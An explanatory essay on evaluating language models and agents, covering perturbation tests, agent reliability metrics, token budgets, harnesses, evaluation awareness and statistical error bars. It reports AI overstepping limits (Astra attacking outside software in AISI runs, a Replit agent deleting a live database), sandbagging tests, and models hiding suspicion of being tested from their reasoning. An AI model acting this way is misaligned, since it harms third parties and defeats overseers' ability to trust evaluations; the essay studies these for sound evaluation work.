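*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) changed the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Six kinds of change (rewording, typing errors, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra length and conflicting instructions) should not affect the answer. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so it is a directional test in which the model should refuse or point out the problem.

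A program and several language-model checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidate items for problems such as a shift in meaning, leaving 4,473. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which were widely used in 2025, and phi4-mini, a small open model, so all four are well behind the frontier.

Changes to the surface of a question had little effect on the two stronger models. On a measure that gives more weight to heavier rewording, o4-mini scored 0.965 on reworded problems and 0.980 on the originals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.917 and 0.943. Irrelevant sentences, which had caused so much trouble in 2024, hardly affected either model. Only GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell below 80% of its normal level when they were added.

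All four models fell below that threshold when the added instructions conflicted with the question. The mildest instructions were suggestions with words like "perhaps", and the strongest were presented as an administrator's orders to override the task. Golsefid counts the original answer as correct in every case. This is reasonable if the added sentences come from someone trying to mislead the model, but less so if they come from a user who has changed their mind. The evaluator has to decide who the sentences are supposed to come from before deciding whether the answer should change.

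On unanswerable questions, the results depended on what was wrong:

| Why the question has no answer | Share of questions where the model noticed |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| The evidence is fabricated | 78–90% |
| The value is not yet knowable | 36–74% |
| The question concerns something that does not exist | 33–67% |
| The premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for phi4-mini |

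The weakest model did best on questions with impossible premises, while the others usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. An evaluator who had only reworded the questions would have missed this and rated o4-mini close to faultless.

The figures for impossible premises probably make the models look worse than they are, though. Golsefid's prompt told every model to return a final numerical answer, which discourages objections to the question. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave only the answer, so they had little opportunity to object. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini wrote out its working and did just as badly. A rerun with a prompt that allowed "this can't happen" as an answer would help show how much the prompt contributed.

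In Golsefid's overall curve, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 0.98 on the original problems to 0.65 at the highest severity level. Most of this drop comes from the impossible premises, which are all at that level, rather than from heavy rewording. Evaluators should report invariance and directional tests separately because they measure different things.

### Reliability in agents

The studies so far change questions that a model answers in one go. Agents work in many steps, so they have more ways to go wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics:

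| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal |
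| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident on the tasks it passes |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks on which it breaks no rules |
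| | Harm severity | How little harm the violations do |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average could hide catastrophic behavior that occurs 1% of the time if the agent behaves well the other 99%.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It is the most up-to-date of these studies, with models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 tasks involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other was the airline part of τ-Bench, excluding the 24 tasks in which a team at Amazon had found errors.

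Each agent attempted every task five times. In separate runs, the researchers changed the format of the data, made 20% of tool calls liable to fail, and used GPT-4o to reword the instructions in the style of real users, with typing errors and abbreviations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-Bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, even though the researchers had set the randomness of the non-reasoning models to its minimum. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

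Nearly all the agents handled broken tools and new data formats well. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the request can lead to a completely different search. Recent models were better calibrated and complied better with the rules on τ-Bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

How much to make of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on the formulas. For a task that the agent passes with probability p, outcome consistency is

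(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

Outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the noise floor, so it equals 1 for an agent that always passes or always fails. If a new model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though the new model is better. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but they also point out that consistent failure probably explains why some models are more consistent on harder tasks. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the metric is calculated. This applies mainly to tasks near the limit of what a model can do, since consistency rises with accuracy once p is above one half.

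Prompt robustness, the accuracy on reworded instructions divided by the normal accuracy and capped at 1, has the opposite weakness because it can miss changes on individual items. The firm's model would score 1 despite its 20 flips, because it passed 80 items each time. The cap also prevents lucky runs from offsetting unlucky ones, so chance alone pulls the measured value slightly below 1. Evaluators who use the metric should publish the flip rate and the noise floor beside it.

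Rabanser and colleagues argue that greater capability does not make measuring reliability redundant. They agree that a model with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can be very different to work with. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one whose failures vary, since its owner can route those tasks to a person. They also concede that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool.

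The main limits are the narrow range of tasks and the use of one harness per benchmark. τ-Bench has only 26 tasks, so each is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy, and small differences between models there mean little. Even so, members of the group used earlier results from 14 models to argue, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that the US guidance on benchmarks should recommend repeated runs and tests with changed wording, formats and tools. The case for repeated runs seems strong even if the gap turns out smaller than it looks.

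### Is it still the same task?

An invariance test assumes that the new item is as hard as the old one, which is often false. A rewording can make a task easier. One GAIA-style example from Rabanser and colleagues asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording mentions that the tower is in France and then asks for the population of Paris, which gives away two of the steps the question was meant to test. If easier and harder rewordings balance out, the average may look stable even though neither kind is a fair test.

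Automatic checks help but can miss changes in meaning. Golsefid required a language model to confirm that the new text implied the original, but a rewording that gives away an extra fact can pass this check because it still implies the original. A second check, on whether the content stayed the same, is more likely to catch the extra fact. The surest method is for people to read a sample of the pairs or, better, attempt both versions.

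Comparing models can also help show whether a rewording made an item harder or a model is sensitive to the wording. If the rewording lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the item has probably become harder. If it lowers one model's score but not those of other models of similar ability, that model is probably sensitive to the wording. The comparison isn't conclusive, because models trained on similar text may share a weakness, but it requires no further testing once the results exist.

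The other common objection is that unnatural changes reveal little about ordinary use. Kodavali and Singh put errors into up to half of a question's words, and few users make that many. Even when the rewordings look natural, nobody knows how often real users would write each one. Jo and Wilson call the true distribution of phrasings unknowable, and their method recovers a model's true ability only if the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question.

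This is a good objection to treating a drop in score as a forecast, but an unnatural change can still expose the cause of a mistake. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma almost stopped making its mistake about randomNum. That result is informative whether or not programmers prefer those names. Unnatural wordings also matter for safeguards. An attacker will use any wording that works, however odd, so the worst result is more informative than the average.

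The wording of a rule that must always hold should hardly affect whether a model follows it. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing the same prohibition in different words would have exposed the weakness beforehand. This is plausible, but it is a judgment in hindsight, since nobody appears to have run the test.

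The firm can get natural variation more easily from its customers' old messages. It can match several real complaints to each bug, run the model on each message several times to establish the noise floor, and compare success rates across the messages. Some messages will leave out a fact that the repair depends on. The firm should put these in a separate directional test, in which the right response is to ask the customer for the missing fact.

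## Sensitivity to the conditions of the test

The firm can also keep its 100 items the same and change the conditions under which the model works. If B's score changes when the firm raises a limit or swaps the harness, the score applies only to the setup tested, and the firm may use a different one.

### Token budget

A token budget limits how long an attempt can be. AISI tests hacking skill in cyber ranges, simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to OpenAI, when AISI raised the budget in its cyber range evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at 100 million.

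AISI's curves for The Last Ones show the average number of steps completed, so the 59% gain probably reflects more steps rather than more finished attacks. For some models, the curve averages 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so it is least certain at the highest token budgets.

A score at a fixed budget can be only a lower bound on capability, because the evaluator counts every unfinished attempt as a failure. Let T be the number of tokens an attempt needs before it succeeds, with T infinite if it never would. With a budget of b tokens, the score estimates

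S(b) = P(T ≤ b)

S(b) can't fall as b grows. Suppose B passes 70 of 100 attempts with 5 million tokens each. If it handed in a wrong repair on the other 30, a larger budget would probably change little. If it ran out of tokens on 25 of them, its score without a limit could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. Evaluators should therefore report how many attempts hit the limit.

This reasoning assumes that the model works the same way whatever the limit is, but an agent that knows its budget may pace itself or rush out an answer near the end. The reasoning also assumes that the model passes only by solving the task, but a longer attempt gives it more time to find a leftover answer file.

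The gain from extra tokens depends heavily on the kind of work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on software engineering benchmarks. On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Even in software, though, extra tokens don't always help much. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed a preliminary estimate of its time horizon.

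A budget cap also affects the longest tasks most, because AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' time horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who sets the budget too low can therefore underestimate both how good models are and how fast they are improving.

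A low token cap can still be useful. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models would pass so many of these tasks that it couldn't calculate time horizons. A low cap is fine for ranking models on a short test, but it is a bad way to show that a model can't do something.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to spend a large budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, compared the two on open-ended problems where software scores every submission. They expressed progress in Elo points, the scale that chess players use, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Independent attempts give a convenient yardstick. If someone makes n attempts and someone else makes m equally good ones, the odds that the best of them all is among the n are n to m, which is a lead of

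400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth exactly 400 points. Four agents, including Codex and Claude Code, at first gained more than this from ten times as many tokens within a single session, and later gained less. Once the gain falls below 400 points, starting a new session helps more than continuing the current one. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, or about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

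As with pass@k, splitting a budget across several attempts works this well only if someone can pick out the best one. The puzzle's automatic score made that easy.

### The cost of a success

Dividing the total cost of a set of real runs by the number that succeeded gives the expected cost of a success. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by the AI security company Irregular, gives two examples from the company's own tests, both at costs many criminals could afford. A leading model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. It solved a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network, in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or about $965 per success.

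The budget also affects the cost per success. In the harder challenge, a successful run cost only $7.15 on average, so most of the money went on long failed runs. If every success had come within the first $10 of spending, stopping each run at $10 would have cut the cost per success to about $240 at most. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same pattern on difficult challenges. As the cap rose, the cost per success started high because few runs succeeded, then fell, and then rose again as the extra tokens went to runs that had already gone wrong.

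The cheapest cap is not always the most informative, though. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Someone who stopped every run at the cheapest cap would miss those successes, however many times they tried.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the same ratio for each problem separately and sets it to infinity when a model can't solve the problem. If A always repairs the same 70 programs and never the other 30, the firm's average cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by 0.7, but each of the 70 repairs costs one attempt and the other 30 are impossible at any price. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and it needs at least a few successes to be useful. After 20 failures in a row, an evaluator knows only that a success is probably not cheap.

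### Effort, harness, tools and serving

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the token budget, because a model that reasons longer at each step can take fewer steps before its tokens run out. Additional reasoning also has diminishing returns. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave small open models between 500 and 16,000 reasoning tokens, mainly on competition mathematics. One model's accuracy rose by 8.7 points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens but by only 3.6 points between 6,000 and 8,000.

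Higher effort can add much more to the cost than to the success rate. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra twice on a benchmark of how code holds up over repeated changes. Astra fully solved 16.33% of the 196 checkpoints at very high effort and 14.80% at medium effort, a difference of three checkpoints. The cost per checkpoint was $3.87 at very high effort and $1.33 at medium, or about $24 and $9 per success. But the two entries also used different versions of the Codex harness, so it is impossible to tell how much of the small difference in success rate comes from effort.

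The harness determines what the model sees at each step, what it remembers and what happens after an error. On CORE-Bench, replacing the standard harness with Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 78% and also lowered the cost. According to the leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard*, the whole test cost $87 with Claude Code, or about $2.50 per solved task. The runs that scored 42% cost between $150 and $170, or at least $8 per solved task.

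By contrast, METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex against its own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference in time horizon for either model. METR points out that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests have no human in them. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work, although no one was there to reply. So a developer's own harness isn't necessarily the strongest one, and the CORE-Bench jump doesn't show how much a harness matters on other tasks.

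Tools determine which actions are possible, as when model B had no database program. They can also change how well a model uses its budget. If tokens help mainly where an agent can check its work, then removing the tool that runs code would probably flatten the curve as well as lower it. Tools can also hurt performance. In one METR task, the agent can query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code used up most of the queries with an automated script without printing the results, so it got no information from them.

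Changes to the serving configuration are the easiest to overlook because the model's name stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may compress a model's numbers to save memory, shorten the text it can take in, or wrap the user's message in the wrong format. It recommends running a few items first and comparing the scores with published ones. This catches a badly broken setup but not a small loss of ability, because differences between harnesses alone can move a score by several points. Developers also make such mistakes, and in September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench figures because of a misconfiguration in its evaluations (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

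### Changing two conditions at once

The obvious way to test all these conditions is to start from a sensible setup and change one thing at a time. This is cheap, and it shows the effect of each change as long as the changes don't depend on each other. On CORE-Bench they did:

| | CORE-Agent (standard harness) | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 of 45 (51%) | 19 of 45 (42%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 45 (42%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

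Suppose an evaluator starts with Opus 4.1 and CORE-Agent, the best combination on the leaderboard at the time. Switching only the model to Opus 4.5 lowers the number of tasks solved by four, and so does switching only the harness to Claude Code. The evaluator concludes that both changes are bad and expects that making them together would leave about 15 tasks solved, but Opus 4.5 with Claude Code solves 35.

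The size of the surprise is the interaction, which is the effect of changing the harness for one model minus its effect for the other:

(35 − 19) − (19 − 23) = 20 tasks

Each cell comes from a single run, so the differences of four tasks may well be due to chance. The interaction is too large for that, because chance would typically produce an interaction of only about seven tasks even if every result in the table were a coin flip.

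The ranking also reverses when the harness changes. Opus 4.1 is ahead with CORE-Agent and far behind with Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* suggests that the newer models may suit Claude Code particularly well, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. METR has preliminary signs of a similar pattern between its two harnesses, with Opus 4.5 doing better in the simple one and GPT-5 in the more elaborate one.

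A factorial grid avoids this problem by testing every combination of conditions. A small grid can also help find the cause of a change in score. In *When "Better" Prompts Hurt*, Commey (2026) replaced task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" one, and a small open model got worse at extracting data and at answering from documents but better at following instructions. Testing the parts of the new prompt under four conditions suggested that the general system message was harmless and that the generic rules caused the decline by conflicting with the task's own rules. Each of the three changes in score amounts to two test cases, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as evidence for the finding.

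The number of attempts in a full grid grows quickly. Two harnesses, three budgets, three effort levels and two providers make 36 combinations. With 100 items and five trials per item in each combination, the firm would need 18,000 attempts per model.

Engineers often run a carefully chosen part of the grid instead. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* contrasts the full grid with a "resolution 3" design, which needs far fewer runs. With three conditions that each have two settings, such a design covers four of the eight combinations, but it can't separate the effect of one condition from the interaction between the other two. If an evaluator had tested the CORE-Bench models and harnesses this way, with reasoning effort as the third condition, the 20-task interaction could have shown up as a large effect of effort. When interactions seem likely, the firm would do better to run the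 full grid on 20 or so items and spend the remaining money on the combinations that matter.

### Reporting every defensible setting

Once the firm has 36 scores for a model, it has to decide which to publish. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016, the firm publishes every score whose settings a reasonable evaluator could have chosen. The evaluator lists the options for every condition and removes those that don't fit the claim, ideally before seeing any scores. The report then gives the whole range of scores and the settings under which the conclusion holds.

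The CORE-Bench leaderboard is in effect an unplanned multiverse analysis. It lists Opus 4.5 under five settings, with scores from 31% to 78%, and Opus 4.1 under five, with scores from 33% to 51%. Opus 4.5 looks far better on top score, but the two models look level on median score, which is 42% for both. The full list shows that Opus 4.5's lead depends almost entirely on one harness.

The settings aren't a random sample, so they shouldn't all count equally. Adding three more outdated harnesses would change the median even though the models would be the same. A setting that no one would use in practice deserves no weight, however many evaluators have used it. The firm should look first at the settings closest to its own, and use the others to see how much the conditions can change before its conclusion no longer holds.

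Many evaluators test a model under several conditions but report the result from only one. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes running each model five times at every level of reasoning effort. It reports only the score at the level where the model did best, much as OpenAI did for Astra. Someone who plans to use medium effort needs the score at that level too.

### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

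Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is also a condition of the test and may change the result as much as the harness does. Evaluators can't set it directly, but they can change the cues that reveal a test. The standard design presents the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. If behaviour differs between them, the score from the test-like version is a poor guide to real use.

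Comparing paired versions of a test only works if they differ in one respect, which is hard to arrange. In one of Apollo Research's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.5 still scored 99.6% when it had an incentive to fail, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI reports that this rate was 0% in the counterfactuals, which left out the incentive, and that in some of its reasoning the model explicitly called the test a sandbagging evaluation.

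The 0% matters more, because it suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test. The two versions therefore differed in both incentive and suspicion. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it suspected a test. A two-by-two grid could separate these explanations by presenting the incentive in both an obvious and a realistic way, though a realistic version of "we will retrain you if you do well" may be hard to write.

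Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if all of those came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of test awareness, the model was still right about 99% of the time in those samples. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so this doesn't settle whether awareness affected accuracy.

OpenAI tries to make the test look like real work. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, replayed each conversation up to the last turn, and let Astra continue with simulated tools. It then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real transcript from each pair of real and simulated ones. Sol picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% for the original transcripts.

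Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour on these tasks and Sol received 73. The gap was about as large among the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This is decent evidence that Astra's lower count isn't just due to it voicing more suspicion. Sol had trouble spotting the simulations, but that doesn't prove that Astra did too.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the scope of the exercise to attack other people's software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't yet know how much that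 influenced it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much less alarming. But in earlier real incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before doing damage.

### Why silence is weak evidence

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Most published rates of evaluation awareness measure only how often models mention being tested, because evaluators get these rates by searching the models' reasoning for such remarks.

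The rate at which models identify evaluations when asked and the rate at which they mention them unprompted can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of runs in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Tracking only unprompted mentions would have suggested that the newer model was less aware.

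Asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt a suspicion that it didn't have while it was working. The wording of the question matters too. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested how well models tell evaluation transcripts from real ones, and found that a prompt that draws out this ability in one family of models may not do so in another.

To create a case with a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a § sign in its reply whenever it believed it was under evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the sign appeared in 99.7% of replies when the prompt reminded the model of its trained identity, but its reasoning mentioned facing a test question in only 17%. None of the three families of interpretability methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity.

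The sign is an imperfect measure of the model's belief. The model may have learned to attach it to anything that looks like an exam question, and silence would not normally come from training a model to keep quiet. But the cues in this experiment were conspicuous, so if the methods fail here, there is little reason to trust them on a subtler case.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention that it suspects a test, that may be becoming even weaker evidence that it has no such suspicion. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about the form of their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With reasoning traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra could therefore leave its suspicions out more easily than its predecessors could, though this doesn't mean that it does.

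Effort settings also affect how often a model voices awareness of being tested. In Apollo's tests, Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at very high effort and 50.6% at maximum effort, so evaluators comparing models on this measure have to match their effort settings. GPT-5.5's rate at very high effort was 27.7%. Astra rarely misbehaved in the same tests, but Apollo believes this reveals little about its alignment either way, because Astra voiced awareness so often and testing lasted only three days.

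Apollo Research has gone further before, declining to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Scheming research*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes what appears to be the same decision and attributes it to how often the model voiced awareness of being tested. In AISI's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, so the rate depends on the tests as well as on the model.

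## Statistical uncertainty in scores and comparisons

A model's score can change between runs of the same test under identical conditions because of random variation between trials. The score also depends on which items happen to be chosen for the test, but this adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, which covers similar items as well as those in the test. The margin of error can therefore be several times larger for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy.

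### Two sources of variance

Suppose a test has n items and the evaluator runs m independent trials on each. Each trial on item i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and the score is the share of all nm trials that succeed.

A single trial on item i either passes or fails, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The average of this quantity over the items is the within-item variance, σ². It is zero for a model that always gets the same result on the same item. Averaging m trials divides an item's variance by m, and averaging over n items divides it by n again. If the items stay fixed, nothing else varies, so the variance of the score around benchmark accuracy is

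σ²/(nm)

Now let the items be a random sample from a population. The chances pᵢ then vary as well, and their variance across the population is the between-item variance, τ². The average of n of them has variance τ²/n. Luck in the trials and luck in the items are uncorrelated, so the variances add up. The variance of the score around generalized accuracy is

τ²/n + σ²/(nm)

Take a test with 200 items and five trials on each, where τ² is 0.14 and σ² is 0.07:

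- Generalized accuracy: 0.14/200 + 0.07/1,000 = 0.00077
- Benchmark accuracy: 0.07/1,000 = 0.00007

The standard error is the square root of the variance, here 2.8 points for generalized accuracy and 0.8 for benchmark accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of evaluations. The margin is ±5.4 points for generalized accuracy and ±1.6 for benchmark accuracy. Both margins are correct, so a margin is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which accuracy it describes.

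These variances are consistent with a model that scores 70%. A single trial on a random item succeeds with probability 0.7, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which always equals τ² + σ². A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 trials as if they came from 1,000 separate items. This gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.21/1,000), or 2.8 points, which is about half the correct margin for generalized accuracy and nearly twice the correct margin for benchmark accuracy.

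Evaluators can estimate standard errors from the trial results without knowing τ² and σ² in advance. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is the standard deviation of the items' success rates divided by √n. For benchmark accuracy, evaluators need to estimate σ², which takes at least two trials per item. The estimate of an item's within-item variance is its success rate times its failure rate, multiplied by m/(m − 1) because small samples understate variance. An item with four passes in five trials contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2.

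Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this split for language models and gave formulas for grouped items, paired comparisons and sample sizes. Miller treated every benchmark as a sample from a larger population, so the formulas give margins of error for generalized accuracy. NIST's AI 800-3 report, published in February 2026, treated benchmark accuracy as a separate quantity to estimate, with its own margin of error. Other researchers have worked on tests that are too small for Miller's formulas or draw their items from too few sources.

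### Why extra trials soon stop helping

In the formula for generalized accuracy, m appears only in the second term. More trials shrink that term towards zero but leave τ²/n untouched. For the same 200 items, the margins in percentage points are:

| Trials per item | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| No limit | 5.2 | 0 |

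Going from five trials to 20 on 200 items adds 3,000 attempts and narrows the margin for generalized accuracy by about 0.2 points. Running 1,000 different items once each would take the same number of attempts as five trials on 200 items and give a margin of 2.8 points. But new items cost money to write and check, so extra trials may still be the cheaper way to get a small improvement.

How quickly the gains from extra trials shrink depends on how the variance divides between τ² and σ². Miller gives the example of a test whose items have success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. In that case τ² is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, so a second trial cuts the variance by a third, four trials cut it by half, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two thirds. In the 200-item example, extra trials can remove at most one third of the variance.

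Two tasks with the same average score can need different evaluation plans. In AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues compared table problems and logic questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A model that scores 83% on both has the same total variance on both, about 0.14, but differences between questions account for more of it in the table problems than in the logic questions, where more comes from differences between attempts at the same question. An evaluator with money for extra attempts should spend it on new questions for the table problems. Repeated trials are more useful for the logic questions than for the table problems.

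Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to its minimum to remove luck from the trials, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a true/false test has success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of a single trial is then 1/4, made up of 1/12 between items and 1/6 within items. At minimum randomness, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it passes every item where its chance was above one half and fails the others. The within-item variance falls to zero, but the between-item variance triples to 1/4. A single trial is as noisy as before, and repeating the items no longer reduces the noise.

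### Small tests and scores near 100%

The margin of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many current benchmarks are too small for this approximation to be reliable. They simulated tests with a known true accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 items, and less often on smaller tests.

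The method fails most visibly for scores near 0% or 100%. A model that passes 20 of 20 items has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 problems on FrontierMath Tier 4, a score of 97.6%, and its interval runs from 93% to 102%, past the maximum possible score.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. With p̂ as the score and z = 1.96, it is

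[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, and for Astra from 87% to 99.6%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this interval or a Bayesian one, which treats every accuracy as equally likely at first and then updates on the results. With S passes on n items, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and standard software can compute the interval from it.

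Bowyer and colleagues concede that the usual intervals work with thousands of items, but see no reason to prefer them even then, since the alternatives are just as easy to use. This argument is convincing for a single score with one trial per item. For more complicated designs, they recommend Bayesian methods that model the structure of the data. These methods did best in simulations, where they had the advantage that the data came from the same distributions they assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

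### Items that share a source

All the formulas so far assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, or one question translated into several languages. If the model misreads the passage, it may fail all the questions about it, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors when items come in related groups. For every pair of items in the same group, the evaluator multiplies one item's difference from the average score by the other's, then sums the products, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance. If items in a group tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

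Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For Anthropic's models, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34, compared with an ordinary one of 0.44. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 9,622 questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent ones would. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

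Evaluators can predict the effect before running anything. If each group has V items and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group, grouping multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (V − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of school maths problems from templates. Qiu ran a small open model on the problems and repeatedly drew sets of 100. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from set to set when each set had one problem from each of 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when it had ten problems from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so the design effect with ten problems per template was 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

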